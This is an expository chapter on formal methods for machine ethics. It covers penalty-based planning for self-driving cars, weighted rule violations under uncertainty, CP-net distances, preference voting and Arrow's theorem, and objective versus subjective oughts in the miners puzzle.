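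### Penalties in AOPL

Tummala and Inclezan extend the policy language AOPL with one new kind of statement:

penalty(*r*, *p*) if *condition*

A penalty of *p* for rule *r* means that an agent incurs *p* points at each step where *r* applies and the agent does not comply. The agent can fail to comply by doing something that is not permitted, omitting something obligatory, or doing something it has a duty not to do. A rule can have several penalties for different degrees of violation. In one traffic example, speeding incurs 1 point for less than 10 mph over the limit, 2 points for 10 to 19 mph over, and 3 points for 20 mph or more over.

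The first step is still to use priorities to determine which rules apply, and the agent incurs no penalty for ignoring a rule that another has overridden. But the agent can break a strict rule and incur a penalty, as with any other rule, because "strict" means only that the rule has no exceptions.

The traffic example has 14 numbered locations and 11 rules. A self-driving car has to get from location 6 to location 10, and a school bus has stopped on one of the roads. A stretch of road takes 5 units of time at more than 55 mph, 10 units at 36 to 55 mph and 15 units at lower speeds. A stop takes 2 units.

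| | Emergency plan | Ordinary plan |
|---|---|---|
| Route | 6, 8, 7, 9, 10 | 6, 11, 12, 14, 13, 10 |
| Speeds (mph) | 45, 85, 45, 85 | 15, 65, 15, stop for the bus, 25, 15 |
| Penalty points | 15 | 0 |
| Time units | 30 | 67 |

The emergency plan incurs 3 penalty points for passing a "Do not enter" sign and 3 for speeding on each of the four stretches, for a total of 15. In emergency mode, the program minimizes time and uses penalties only to break ties. Ordinary mode reverses these priorities. The program therefore never compares the 37 units of time saved with the 15 points, and in an emergency it would accept the same 15 points to save a single unit. Tummala and Inclezan suggest another mode that avoids this by choosing the plan with the lowest penalty among those that arrive by a deadline.

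The penalty scale also has a weakness. It stops at 3 points, so a car already 20 mph over the limit gets no further penalty for going faster. The emergency plan drives at 45 mph on the two stretches with a 15 mph limit. By the stated times and penalties, driving at 85 mph there would have saved another 10 units of time with no added penalty, so either some further limit applies on those stretches or the plan is not the fastest.

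### Harm to people

With only these penalties, a car that prioritizes saving time could drive through a group of pedestrians and incur just 3 points. Tummala and Inclezan therefore give the rules about pedestrians and school buses a much higher penalty, such as 50, and add a hard constraint that excludes any plan that incurs it. The number 50 then only marks which plans to exclude, since no amount of saved time can outweigh it.

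They compare their system with one that Harders and Inclezan published in 2023, whose "Risky" mode ignores the rules and looks for the plan with the fewest actions. In one scenario, the route from location 6 to location 4 passes through location 5, where pedestrians are crossing. The older system drives to 5 at 65 mph and continues at 15 mph without stopping. The new one drives to 5 at 85 mph, stops, and continues at 45 mph. Its plan has three actions instead of two but takes 17 of the paper's time units instead of 20.

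If every plan would harm someone, the hard constraint leaves the car with no plan. For such cases, Tummala and Inclezan suggest replacing the constraint with an instruction to minimize the high penalties before considering time or anything else. Whoever controls the car has to make that change, so the car cannot switch to the new instruction on its own.

The protection also covers only what the rules describe as dangerous. Driving at 85 mph in a 25 mph zone puts people at risk even if nobody is crossing yet, but the program treats it as ordinary speeding. It plans as if each action had one certain outcome, so it cannot represent a 1% chance of hitting someone.

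### How long the planning takes

The new system was about ten times faster than the older one in the Rooms domain, where an agent moves between nine rooms with locked doors, fires and contamination, under rules such as using a key before a badge. Tummala and Inclezan attribute the speedup to the new system's simpler measures of a plan's quality. But in the traffic domain, the older system was faster in every scenario.

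| Domain | New system | New system, improved | Older system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms, 14 scenarios | 0.15–0.42 s | not reported | 2.3–3.4 s |
| Traffic, 10 scenarios with 6 speeds | 3.6–5.5 s | 2.6–3.4 s | 0.6–1.8 s |
| Traffic, 3 scenarios with 11 speeds | 12.6–18.6 s | 4.5–6.0 s | 0.6–1.2 s |

The new system takes longer to plan in traffic because it does more computation to choose speeds. The older one can choose 5 mph in a 25 mph zone because it judges a plan by the number of actions, not by how long they take. The improved version considers a rule only when the action it governs is physically possible, so it does not check whether a car should stop at a place where the car is not located. Planning still takes several seconds, which is a long time for a car that has to react to a pedestrian but would hardly matter for a hospital robot planning its next trip.

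### Violations when actions have uncertain effects

Kasenberg and Scheutz attach their weights to rules in linear temporal logic, and their robot knows only the probability of each result of its actions. A simple approach would be to maximize the probability of obeying every rule. But if that probability is zero whatever the robot does, all policies tie and the robot has no guidance. Their method lets the robot suspend a rule for a while, at a cost:

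1. Turn each rule into an automaton, a small machine that follows the run and records what matters for whether the rule is satisfied.
2. At each step, let the robot choose an ordinary action and also decide, for each rule, whether to keep or suspend it. The automaton of a suspended rule ignores that step.
3. Charge the robot γᵗ × *w* for suspending a rule of weight *w* at step *t*, where γ is a discount factor, here 0.99.
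4. Combine the automata with the model of the robot's surroundings, and find the regions in which the robot can stay for ever while satisfying the rules, apart from the suspensions it pays for.
5. Calculate the policy that reaches and stays in such a region at the lowest expected cost.

During the run, the robot also reconsiders which past suspensions would explain its history with the smallest penalty. After an unlucky event, it may decide to count an earlier step as a suspension.

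Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this on their simulated vacuum cleaner in two rooms, with weights of 40,000 for injuries, 200 for damage to the robot, 5 for interruptions and 1 for dirty rooms. At each step, the simulated person changes rooms with a probability of 0.125 and, in the first three scenarios, makes a mess with a probability of 0.2.

| Scenario | Costs | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
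| New messes and a limited battery, with only the cleaning rule | perfect cleanliness is impossible | cleans, and recharges when it has to |
| A puddle that would damage the robot but dries in three steps | wait: 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 ≈ 2.97; vacuum: 200 | waits, and cleans the other room if necessary |
| Broken glass that could injure the person | ignore for one step: 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001; vacuum: 200 | vacuums up the glass and damages itself |
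| Broken glass, but the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone | warn and leave the glass: 103.96; vacuum: 200 | interrupts the call and leaves the glass |

In the last scenario, reaching the person takes one step, and the probability that they are still on the phone is 0.8. The expected cost of interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The cost of leaving the room dirty forever is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

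That 100 depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.996, the discounted cost of a room that stays dirty for ever is 250, and warning the person brings the total to about 254. The robot would then vacuum up the glass and damage itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz use discounting to keep the sums finite, but acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. They mention long-run average cost as an alternative, but a temporary violation would not count under that measure.

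Like any finite penalty, the weight on injuries also implies a level of acceptable risk. If the robot could not warn anyone, and the glass injured someone with probability *p* at each step, the penalty for leaving the glass there for ever would be 100 × (1 + 40,000*p*). If *p* is below 1 in 40,000, this is less than 200, so the robot would protect itself and leave the glass.

The method requires the probability of every effect in advance, and its memory use and computing time grow exponentially with the number of rules. Four rules give 16 combinations of "keep" and "suspend" at each step, and twenty give over a million.

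### When people accept rule-breaking

Another approach is to find out when people think breaking a rule is acceptable. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied the rule against cutting in line. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each person read about one of three places: a deli (12 scenarios), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). In one scenario, a customer who has dropped a spoon wants a new one. In another, a traveller's flight leaves in 20 minutes.

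Participants said whether cutting in line was acceptable. They also rated how much better or worse off it would leave the person cutting, people at various places in the line, and everyone if all people in that situation did the same. Half gave their ratings before their verdicts, but the order made no significant difference in any scenario.

Approval varied by degrees across scenarios, so people were not simply applying the rule "never cut in line". Nor were they applying the slightly subtler rule that one may cut only if one doesn't want the main service, such as buying food at the deli. Of all the ratings, the one about everyone doing the same correlated most strongly with the verdicts. The benefit to the person cutting had no clear influence on the verdicts.

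Awad and colleagues represent these judgements in an extended CP-net called a SEP-net, which has three kinds of variables:

- scenario variables, such as the place and the reason, which the agent cannot choose and has no preferences about;
- evaluation variables, such as the harm to the last person in line, which the agent estimates from the scenario;
- preference variables, here whether cutting in line is acceptable.

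A hospital robot could use such a network to decide whether to enter a lift ahead of a waiting porter. An arrow directly from the place to the verdict represents a quick judgement, such as "never in the emergency department". Arrows that pass through the evaluation variables represent a more careful judgement, which takes into account how long the porter would wait. The network never compares outcomes from different scenarios, because the robot can't choose which scenario it is in.

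In a later summary under the same title, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) report how well such networks predict a participant's verdict from the scenario and that person's ratings. The best SEP-net was right 78.7% of the time, the same as XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many decision trees. A random forest reached 76.5% and a support vector machine 71.2%. The SEP-net took 22 milliseconds to train and XGBoost took 109. The SEP-net's advantages over XGBoost are therefore that it trains faster and is easier to inspect, although Awad and colleagues describe it as outperforming standard methods.

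The network has a separate value for each of the 25 reasons, so it cannot produce a verdict for a new reason, whereas people judge new cases easily. The direct arrow from place to verdict is also uncertain. Participants judged the airport scenarios differently from the others, but each place had its own set of reasons, so the airport excuses may just have been better or worse. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes an extension of the study with 403 participants and a fourth place, a classroom, and uses the scenarios to test language models.

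### Who sets the penalties, and whether to add them up

Tummala and Inclezan expect experts in the field and ethicists to set penalties together, and their own scale of 1 to 3 is only an illustration. Surveys like the one about cutting in line could show the experts where their penalties differ from common opinion. But Awad and colleagues stress that they studied what people think is right, not what is right. Most people in a line may also approve of something that disadvantages whoever is last.

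The party that sets the penalties may have an interest in the result. Naumov and Yew discuss a 2016 remark by a Mercedes-Benz manager that a self-driving car should save the person inside it if that is the only life it can be sure of saving. They model this by scoring each action by the number of people in the car it is certain to kill, minus the lowest such number among the available actions, and allowing only actions that score zero. If everyone were counted instead, actions certain to kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people would score 0, 4, 0 and 2. Subtracting the minimum guarantees that at least one action is always allowed, but whoever writes the definition decides whether pedestrians count. Mercedes-Benz later withdrew the policy, saying that German law does not permit choosing one person over another.

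Even well-chosen penalties may not be suitable for adding. Suppose one plan breaks a single 3-point rule and another breaks two 2-point rules. The program chooses the first plan because its total is 3 rather than 4. If the experts had assigned 5 points instead of 3 to the most serious violations, the program would choose the second plan, although the order of seriousness is the same. The choice depends on how many moderate violations equal a serious one, which experts have not specified if they only meant to sort violations into minor, moderate and serious.

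The total also depends on how the programmer describes the world. AOPL counts penalties at each step, so if the programmer divides one stretch of road into two, the same speeding adds 6 points instead of 3. If children are crossing in front of a stopped school bus, two rules apply to what may be a single danger, and a car that drives on incurs both penalties.

Like any additive score, the total also doesn't reflect how violations interact. Failing to give notice is usually only a nuisance, but it makes fast driving in the ward corridor more dangerous because nobody knows to step aside. The hospital would have to anticipate each such combination and give it its own penalty.

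Adding penalties is easiest to defend for small, separate violations of the same kind, such as late deliveries to different wards, where two are about twice as bad as one. For more serious violations, the hospital could show its staff pairs of complete plans and ask which they would prefer the robot to carry out. If they prefer the plan with the higher total penalty, either the individual penalties are wrong or they should not be added.

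## Comparing an agent's preferences with ethical principles and with other agents'

Whole orderings can conflict, as can individual rules. Rossi and Mattei, in *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (2018), mention people who have to combine their taste in food with a doctor's advice to follow a diet. The economist Amartya Sen argued that morality involves ranking whole preference orderings as well as actions. Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017), in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, suggest applying this idea by measuring how far a person's CP-net is from a "moral CP-net".

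This idea became a procedure, for which *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018) makes the case. As Rossi and Mattei describe it, the procedure has four steps:

1. Write the user's preferences as one CP-net and the ethical principles as another.
2. Measure the distance between the two.
3. If the distance is below a threshold, follow the user's preferences.
4. Otherwise, go down the user's ranking to the first decision that is close enough to the ethical principles, as judged by a second threshold.

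### Measuring the distance

Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, define the distance by going through every pair of outcomes. A pair adds

- 0 if both CP-nets order it the same way or both leave it incomparable;
- 1 if they order it in opposite ways;
- *p* if one orders it and the other leaves it incomparable.

They then divide the sum by the number of pairs that at least one of the CP-nets orders, so identical CP-nets have a distance of 0 and exactly opposite ones have a distance of 1. The penalty *p* is at least 0.5 and less than 1. If it were smaller, the distance between two CP-nets could be greater than the sum of their distances to a third CP-net that leaves a pair incomparable.

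Suppose a hurried pharmacist prefers the tunnel to the ward corridor and fast to slow on both routes. The hospital's ethical principles rank the routes and the speeds in the tunnel the same way, but rank slow above fast in the ward. Four of the six pairs of outcomes have the same order in both CP-nets. "Ward, fast" and "ward, slow" have opposite orders, which adds 1. The principles rank "tunnel, slow" above "ward, fast", while the pair is incomparable in the pharmacist's CP-net, which adds 0.5 if *p* = 0.5. The distance is 1.5/6 = 0.25.

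The number of pairs grows exponentially with the number of variables, so Loreggia and colleagues also give two approximations. One requires an order of the variables in which parents come before their children in both CP-nets. It ranks outcomes by the first variable, breaks ties by the second, and so on, and counts the pairs that the two resulting rankings reverse. A program doesn't have to write out the rankings, because each table row on which the CP-nets differ reverses a fixed number of pairs:

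2^(*f* + *m* − 1 − *k*)

*m* is the number of variables, *f* is the number of variables after the row's variable in the order, and *k* is the number of parents that variable has in the two CP-nets combined. For the pharmacist, *m* = 2, and the only differing row concerns speed in the ward, so *f* = 0 and *k* = 1. That row reverses one of the six pairs, which gives a distance of about 0.17 instead of 0.25. The other approximation does not need a shared order.

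Because they lacked real data, Loreggia and colleagues tested both approximations on random CP-nets, 1,000 for each size from two to nine yes-or-no variables. With nine variables, the exact distance took about 33 seconds to compute and the approximations took 27 milliseconds. When used to decide which of two CP-nets was closer to a third, the approximation with a shared order was wrong about 9% of the time and the other about 13%. For CP-nets without a shared order, the second approximation's mean error settled at around 7%, but overestimates and underestimates cancel out in this mean, so single errors can be much larger.

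### What a small distance can hide

If the first threshold is 0.3, the pharmacist passes, and the robot follows the pharmacist's preferences. This is harmless while the tunnel is open, because both CP-nets then rank "tunnel, fast" first. When the tunnel closes, the robot drives fast through the ward. The threshold doesn't prevent this because the distance is an average over all pairs of outcomes, and the danger comes from only one pair.

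The problem gets worse with more variables. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no variables, the last of which is whether the robot pushes patients aside. This variable has five parents, and the user approves of pushing in just one of the 32 combinations of their values. That difference reverses 2^(0 + 9 − 5) = 16 of the 523,776 pairs of outcomes, a distance of 0.00003. Suppose also that the first variable is which of two equally safe lifts to take. An ordinary CP-net cannot express indifference, so the ethical principles must rank one lift above the other. A user who prefers the other lift has a distance of just over 0.5. The first user would pass under almost any threshold, and the second would fail.

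The approximate distance can also depend on the order in which the program lists the variables. If two people disagree only about notice, and route and notice are independent, the exact distance between them is 1/2, but the approximate distance is 1/3 when route is listed first and 2/3 when notice is listed first.

The second threshold has a similar weakness. Suppose the tunnel is closed, the best trip under the principles is "ward, slow, notice", and the pharmacist wants to go fast without notice. If the robot accepts any trip that differs from the ethical one in at most one variable, it may choose "ward, fast, notice", which is still dangerous.

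The definition of the distance doesn't determine whether 0.1 or 0.3 is a reasonable threshold. Loreggia and colleagues say that external priorities, such as ethical principles or safety constraints, should override a person's preferences when the two conflict. But if the first threshold is loose enough for the pharmacist's preferences to pass, preferences will override principles in some cases. The distance is better suited to flagging deviations, for instance by showing a hiring committee which members' rankings have drifted from its diversity guidelines. Rossi and Mattei also leave open who should choose the principles, which differ between cultures and change over time.

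### Letting the ethical ordering prevail

An alternative is to merge the two CP-nets so that one of them always wins. Henckens, Mohajeri Parizi and Sileno (2021), in *Enriching a CP-Net by Asymmetric Merging*, keep every preference in an initial CP-net and use a second one only to fill its gaps. They have in mind, among other things, systems of norms in which a higher authority prevails. With the ethical principles as the initial CP-net, the method works as follows:

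1. Expand the rows of both CP-nets until each row's condition mentions every other variable.
2. Where the principles have no row for a condition, copy the user's row.
3. Where both have a row, add any values that only the user ranks, provided they fit without changing the ethical order.
4. Combine the rows again into compact tables.

Suppose the only ethical principle is that driving slowly is better than driving fast in the ward. The merged CP-net adds the pharmacist's preference for driving fast in the tunnel but keeps the robot slow in the ward, and nobody has to choose a threshold.

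The third step can add preferences that nobody stated. Suppose that, under the principles, handing the medicine to a nurse is better than putting it in a locked cabinet, which is better than leaving it on an open shelf. The pharmacist prefers putting it in a refrigerator to using either the cabinet or the shelf. The method then treats the nurse and the refrigerator as equally good, although nobody compared them.

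The merged tables can also be inconsistent, because the published algorithm checks for clashes only between rows about the same variable. Suppose that under the principles, slow is better with notice and fast is better without it, and no principle covers when to give notice. The pharmacist wants notice when the robot is fast and none when it is slow. The method copies the pharmacist's rows, which creates the same cycle of preferences about speed and notice as in the earlier example. A program should therefore test the merged CP-net for cycles before using it.

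Henckens and colleagues estimate that merging takes at most about *n*⁵ steps for *n* variables. But by their definition, if the variables are yes-or-no, the first step turns one unconditional row into 2^(*n* − 1) rows, which is over 500 million for thirty variables.

### Voting over CP-nets

For a robot that serves several people, Greene and colleagues propose writing the basic ethical laws as hard constraints, which no number of votes can override. They also raise the possibility of counting the ethical principles as one more vote, but under majority rule two users' votes could then override the principles.

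*mCP nets* (Rossi, Venable and Walsh, 2004) combines the CP-nets of *m* agents into an mCP-net. Each agent votes on a pair of outcomes according to its own CP-net. Under Pareto voting, the strictest rule, one outcome beats another only if every agent prefers it or is indifferent. Under majority voting, the agents who prefer it must outnumber those who prefer the other outcome and those who find the two incomparable combined.

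*Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (Lukasiewicz and Malizia, 2018) gives an example in which Alice, Bob and Chuck are choosing a dinner. All three prefer meat with red wine to fish with red wine, so the fish dinner loses under both majority and Pareto voting. Alice and Chuck also prefer meat with red wine to meat with white, but Bob doesn't, so meat with white wine loses under majority voting but no dinner beats it under Pareto voting.

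Majority preference can also run in a circle. Suppose the robot has a third route, through the courtyard, and three people rank the routes:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | tunnel | ward | courtyard |
| Nurse | ward | courtyard | tunnel |
| Porter | courtyard | tunnel | ward |

The pharmacist and the porter prefer the tunnel to the ward. The pharmacist and the nurse prefer the ward to the courtyard. The nurse and the porter prefer the courtyard to the tunnel. Each person's ranking is transitive, but every route loses to another by two votes to one. If the robot holds a vote between two routes and then between the winner and the third, the result depends on which pair it starts with. The courtyard wins if the first vote is between the tunnel and the ward, and the tunnel wins if the first vote is between the ward and the courtyard.

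Rossi and colleagues state that an unbeaten outcome always exists under their voting rules because two outcomes can never beat each other. This is false for majority voting, where three outcomes can still beat one another in a circle, as the three routes do. Lukasiewicz and Malizia study acyclic CP-nets with yes-or-no variables and a limited number of paths between them. For these nets, testing whether one outcome beats another is NP-complete under both Pareto and majority voting. An unbeaten outcome always exists under Pareto voting, but deciding whether one exists under majority voting is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP.

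Voting on one variable at a time is easier but can choose an outcome that every voter hates. Suppose the robot can announce itself with a message, a chime or a flashing light. Each of three nurses wants a different pair of these signals and hates getting all three. In separate votes, every signal wins by two to one, so the robot uses all three. Sequential voting, in which the nurses learn each result before the next vote, helps here. When they vote on the light, they know that the message and the chime have won, so all three reject it. But sequential voting can still produce a poor result when someone's preference about an earlier variable depends on a later one. The nurses' preferences are of this kind, because whether they want the message depends on whether the robot will also use the chime and the light. To guarantee good results, researchers have often assumed that nobody has such preferences.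 Lukasiewicz and Malizia consider this restriction severe, and voting on whole outcomes does not require it.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The circle of routes illustrates a more general limit, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved. As Rossi and colleagues state the theorem, no voting system that puts three or more options in a complete order can meet all of these conditions:

- freedom: any ranking is a possible result;
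- transitivity: the group's preferences are transitive;
- independence: the result for two options depends only on how people vote on those two;
- monotonicity: an option can't do worse because a voter comes to prefer it;
- no dictator: the result depends on more than one particular voter.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to mCP-nets, because they can leave outcomes incomparable. But each of the five voting rules that Rossi and colleagues examine still lacks at least one desirable property.

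| Voting rule | One outcome beats another if | What the rule gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | every agent prefers it or is indifferent | a complete ranking |
| Majority | its supporters outnumber everyone else who isn't indifferent | transitivity |
| Max | its supporters outnumber its opponents, and also outnumber those who find the pair incomparable | transitivity |
| Lex | the most important agent who isn't indifferent prefers it | the ban on dictators |
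| Rank | it is fewer steps from the agents' best outcomes, added over all agents | independence |

Pareto voting meets all five conditions, but it leaves the three routes unranked, so the robot still can't choose between them. The Lex rule suits a hospital with a clear chain of command. If the ethical principles come first in that chain, they become the "dictator", which may be what the hospital wants. But the principles then determine the order of every pair they rank, including the two equally safe lifts. Where they leave a pair incomparable, the result is incomparable too, and the robot never consults the users.

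### Negotiating instead of voting

George and Ozaki, in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, look for a middle ground, made up of weaker statements that conflict with nobody's individual statements, whereas voting takes everyone's preferences as they stand. In their example, one person would rather save one adult and four children than two adults, three children and three dogs, and another person would rather do the opposite. A possible middle ground leaves out the dogs and ranks saving one adult and four children at least as high as saving two adults and three children. George and Ozaki prove that a middle ground may not exist and that there may be more than one. Even if people find one, it may not be enough to settle the decision.

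Some conflicts exist only because an agent lacks information. *Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019) considers two self-driving cars. With complete information, the cars are in conflict if each could achieve its goals with the other's help but they cannot achieve all their goals together. With incomplete information, a car believes it may be in conflict if it has no plan that works whatever the other car might reasonably do.

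In their main example, car A is approaching an obstacle in its lane, and car B is coming up behind it in the next lane. A wants to change lanes after B has passed if B is fast, but in front of B if B is slow. A's radar indicates that B is fast, while its lidar, a laser sensor, indicates that B is slow. The cars try four steps, each of which requires more cooperation and leaves them less privacy:

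1. They share observations. If B reports that it is fast and A trusts B more than its own sensors, A waits for B to pass, and the conflict is over.
2. They share plans. If B might still brake, A asks whether it intends to. If B answers that it will keep its speed, A can wait for it to pass.
3. They share goals. If B won't reveal its plans, A asks B to adopt A's goal that B should stay fast. If B agrees, the conflict is over.
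4. They agree on which goals to give up. If A wants to change lanes at once and B wants to keep driving fast, they can't both succeed. They keep the goals of avoiding a collision and letting B drive fast, and A waits.

In the first three steps, the cars can resolve the conflict without either giving up a goal. A vote would skip these steps and might make one car give way because of a faulty sensor. But negotiation depends on honest answers, since A could pull out into B's path if B lied about its speed. Damm and colleagues tested a prototype on a small case study and did not aim for efficiency. Their algorithm checks every possible strategy and treats any third car as part of the surroundings.

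The fourth step also requires a numerical value for each combination of goals. The two cars have five goals between them, which form 32 combinations. Damm and colleagues say these values have to reflect morality and law, but they don't derive the values. In the example, B's goals take priority because B is in the fast lane, and the negotiation works only if A accepts that rule too.

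## What an agent ought to do when it does not know the facts

Two self-driving cars may have time to compare observations, but an agent often has to act alone on what it knows. Suppose the sensor at the tunnel entrance reports an obstruction when the tunnel is clear. The objective ought is what is best given all the facts, so objectively the robot ought to take the tunnel. The subjective ought is what is best given what the agent knows or believes, so subjectively the robot may be right to take the ward corridor. The robot has to choose without all the facts, though an inspector who reads its log the next day may have them.

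### Ten miners and two shafts

Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, discuss a case from Donald Regan and Derek Parfit. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, and flood water is coming. The rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in. They have enough sandbags to block only one shaft, and blocking it would send all the water into the other. If they block neither, both shafts will half fill and only the lowest miner will drown.

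| Miners saved | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

Nearly everyone agrees that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. Yet a short argument leads to the opposite conclusion:

1. If the miners are in A, we ought to block A.
2. If the miners are in B, we ought to block B.
3. The miners are in A or in B.
4. Suppose they are in A. Then, by line 1, we ought to block A.
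5. Suppose they are in B. Then, by line 2, we ought to block B.
6. So either we ought to block A or we ought to block B.
7. Either way, we ought to block one of the shafts.

Lines 4 and 5 use modus ponens, the rule that lets one infer *q* from "if *p*, then *q*" and *p*. A rescue robot that stored lines 1 and 2 as rules and reasoned by cases would conclude that it had to block a shaft but would not know which one.

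The blog post *monotonicity and inadvisable oughts* (2020) disputes the last step, which assumes that if one ought to do something specific, one also ought to do anything more general that it implies. Ross used the same assumption to derive a duty to mail a letter or burn it. The post objects that one way to "block a shaft" is to block the wrong one and kill everybody. But rejecting line 7 doesn't solve the puzzle, because line 6 already contradicts "block neither".

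### Which step to give up

An objectivist accepts the argument and denies that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. To explain how people can tell what they ought to do, G. E. Moore suggested that they may claim an action is right if it is probably the best one. This doesn't help the rescuers, who know that blocking neither is not the best action. Kolodny and MacFarlane add the case of a driver at a blind crossing on a country road. Speeding through is very probably best, since another car is unlikely, but the driver still ought to slow down. If the only hazard were a mud puddle, speeding might be fine. The decision depends on how bad the unlikely result is, and a ranking of results from best to worst doesn't contain that information.

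A subjectivist rejects lines 1 and 2 and accepts only "if we *know* that the miners are in A, we ought to block A". This makes advice hard to explain. Suppose someone who knows that the miners are in A tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block A." If "ought" depends on what the rescuers know, this advice is false, although following it would save everyone.

A common reply in ethics is that "ought" is ambiguous. Lines 1 and 2 are true of the objective ought, and "block neither" is true of the subjective ought, so there is no contradiction. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that the adviser and the rescuers would then be talking about different things, and the adviser's "No" would make no sense. They also argue that two senses are not enough. Suppose an adviser doesn't know where the miners are but understands how the water will flow:

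| Miners saved, as the adviser knows | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 9 | 9 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 10 | 0 |

The adviser says that the rescuers ought to block A. Blocking A is best given what the adviser knows, but not given what the rescuers know, nor given all the facts, wherever the miners are. This requires a third sense of "ought", and advisers with different information would require more. The need for extra senses is a serious objection to a theory of the English word, but a designer can handle it by labelling each ought with the information behind it, such as "given the robot's sensors" or "given the dispatcher's map".

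Other replies change the logical form of lines 1 and 2. One reads line 1 as "it ought to be that, if the miners are in A, we block A", and reads line 2 the same way. Line 4 then no longer follows, but the standard semantics still implies that the rescuers ought to block a shaft. In every ideal world where the miners are in A, the rescuers block A, and likewise for B. Since the miners are in one or the other, the rescuers block a shaft in every ideal world.

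The conditional obligations O(block A | miners in A) and O(block B | miners in B) have the same problem if they rest on a fixed ranking of outcomes. In the best outcomes, all ten miners survive because the rescuers block the right shaft. An agent that looks only for the best outcome, as the hospital robot does with its CP-net, will therefore never choose to save nine for certain. Kolodny and MacFarlane point out that a conditional operator can avoid this only if the ranking changes with the available information.

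### Giving up modus ponens

Caso (2026), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, summarizes Kolodny and MacFarlane's two main claims: "ought" is always relative to a body of information, and modus ponens can fail with words like "ought." In their semantics, an information state *i* is the set of worlds that could be actual as far as anyone relevant knows.

- "We ought to do *q*" is true if *q* holds in all the worlds that are best given *i*.
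- "If *p*, we ought to do *q*" is true if "we ought to do *q*" is true once the worlds without *p* have been removed from *i*.

The rescuers' information state includes both locations, and in the best worlds given that state they block neither shaft, so "we ought to block neither" is true. If we remove the worlds with the miners in B, the rescuers block A in the best of the remaining worlds, so line 1 is true. Line 2 is true for the same reason. Now suppose that the miners are in fact in A. The condition of line 1 holds, but the rescuers' information hasn't changed, so "we ought to block A" is still false, and modus ponens has led from true premises to a false conclusion.

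Few logicians would give up this rule willingly. Kolodny and MacFarlane argue that it is to blame because a similar paradox arises without any reasoning by cases. We accept that if the miners are in A, we ought to block A, and that it is not true that we ought to block A. We then conclude that the miners are not in A, even though we cannot work out where they are from what we ought to do.

Most everyday uses of modus ponens are still safe. It is safe when the agent already knows the condition holds, and generally safe when the conclusion doesn't depend on anyone's information, as in "if they are in A, they have a jackhammer". A robot can therefore apply a duty's rule to established facts, but not to a supposition. The simplest input/output logic already works this way. Neither condition follows from "A or B", so it outputs neither duty, but it also doesn't output "block neither".

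Charlow, in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Dominance Reasoning*, reports a fairly broad consensus that one can keep modus ponens by redefining what it means for a conclusion to follow, and then offers a new counterexample. The dispute makes little difference to a robot's design, since either way the robot must not treat supposing that the miners are in A like learning that they are.

### Three bets on a hidden coin

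The same mistake appears in logics that combine obligation with knowledge. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) discusses three puzzles by John Horty. Someone places a coin heads up or tails up and hides it. An agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet.

| Case | Correct bet | Wrong bet | No bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10 | €0 | €5 |
| 2 | €10 | €0 | €10 |
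| 3 | €10 | €0 | €0 |

An obvious approach is to keep the objective ought and add an operator K for knowledge, where K *p* is true if *p* holds in every situation that the agent cannot rule out. This gives the wrong results:

- In case 1, the best action is to bet on heads if the coin is heads up and on tails if it is tails up. Both are bets, so the agent "knows that it ought to bet", although it could lose a certain €5.
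- In case 2, the correct bet and not betting are equally good, whichever way up the coin is. So the agent has no duty to refrain, although refraining guarantees €10 and betting puts it at risk.
- In case 3, only a winning bet is best, so the agent "knows that it ought to win". This is no help, because it doesn't know how to win.

The operator K checks each situation separately, and a different action is best in each. To get better results, the logic has to follow the same action through all the situations. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen do this with a subjective dominance ordering. When each action has one result per situation, as here, it works like this:

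1. One action is at least as good as another if its result is at least as good in every situation that the agent cannot rule out.
2. It dominates the other if, in addition, the other is not at least as good as it.
3. The agent subjectively ought to bring about *p* if every undominated action brings about *p* in all those situations.

The pairs in the next table are the payoffs if the coin is heads up and if it is tails up.

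| Case | Bet on heads | Bet on tails | No bet | Undominated | Subjective ought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 5, 5 | all three | no duty to bet or to refrain |
| 2 | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 10, 10 | no bet | refrain |
| 3 | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 | both bets | bet, but no duty to win |

The paper lists refraining as undominated in case 3 as well. But either bet dominates refraining by the paper's own definition, because a bet can win €10 and can't yield less than €0. The agent therefore ought to bet. It has no subjective duty to win, because each bet loses in one of the two situations.

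In this logic, if an agent subjectively ought to do something, it knows that it ought to and can knowingly do it. Horty's own solution, which classifies actions into types, gives much the same results. But Ramírez Abarca and Broersen object that agents in Horty's models can never know which action they are performing.

The dominance ordering doesn't solve the miners' puzzle, though. Blocking A saves 10 or 0 miners, blocking B saves 0 or 10, and blocking neither saves 9 either way. This is the same pattern as in case 1, so all three actions are undominated and the rescuers are permitted to risk all ten lives. Likewise, if not betting paid €9.99 in case 1, the agent would still have no duty to refrain. Dominance depends only on which results are better, not on how much better or how likely they are.

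### Expected value

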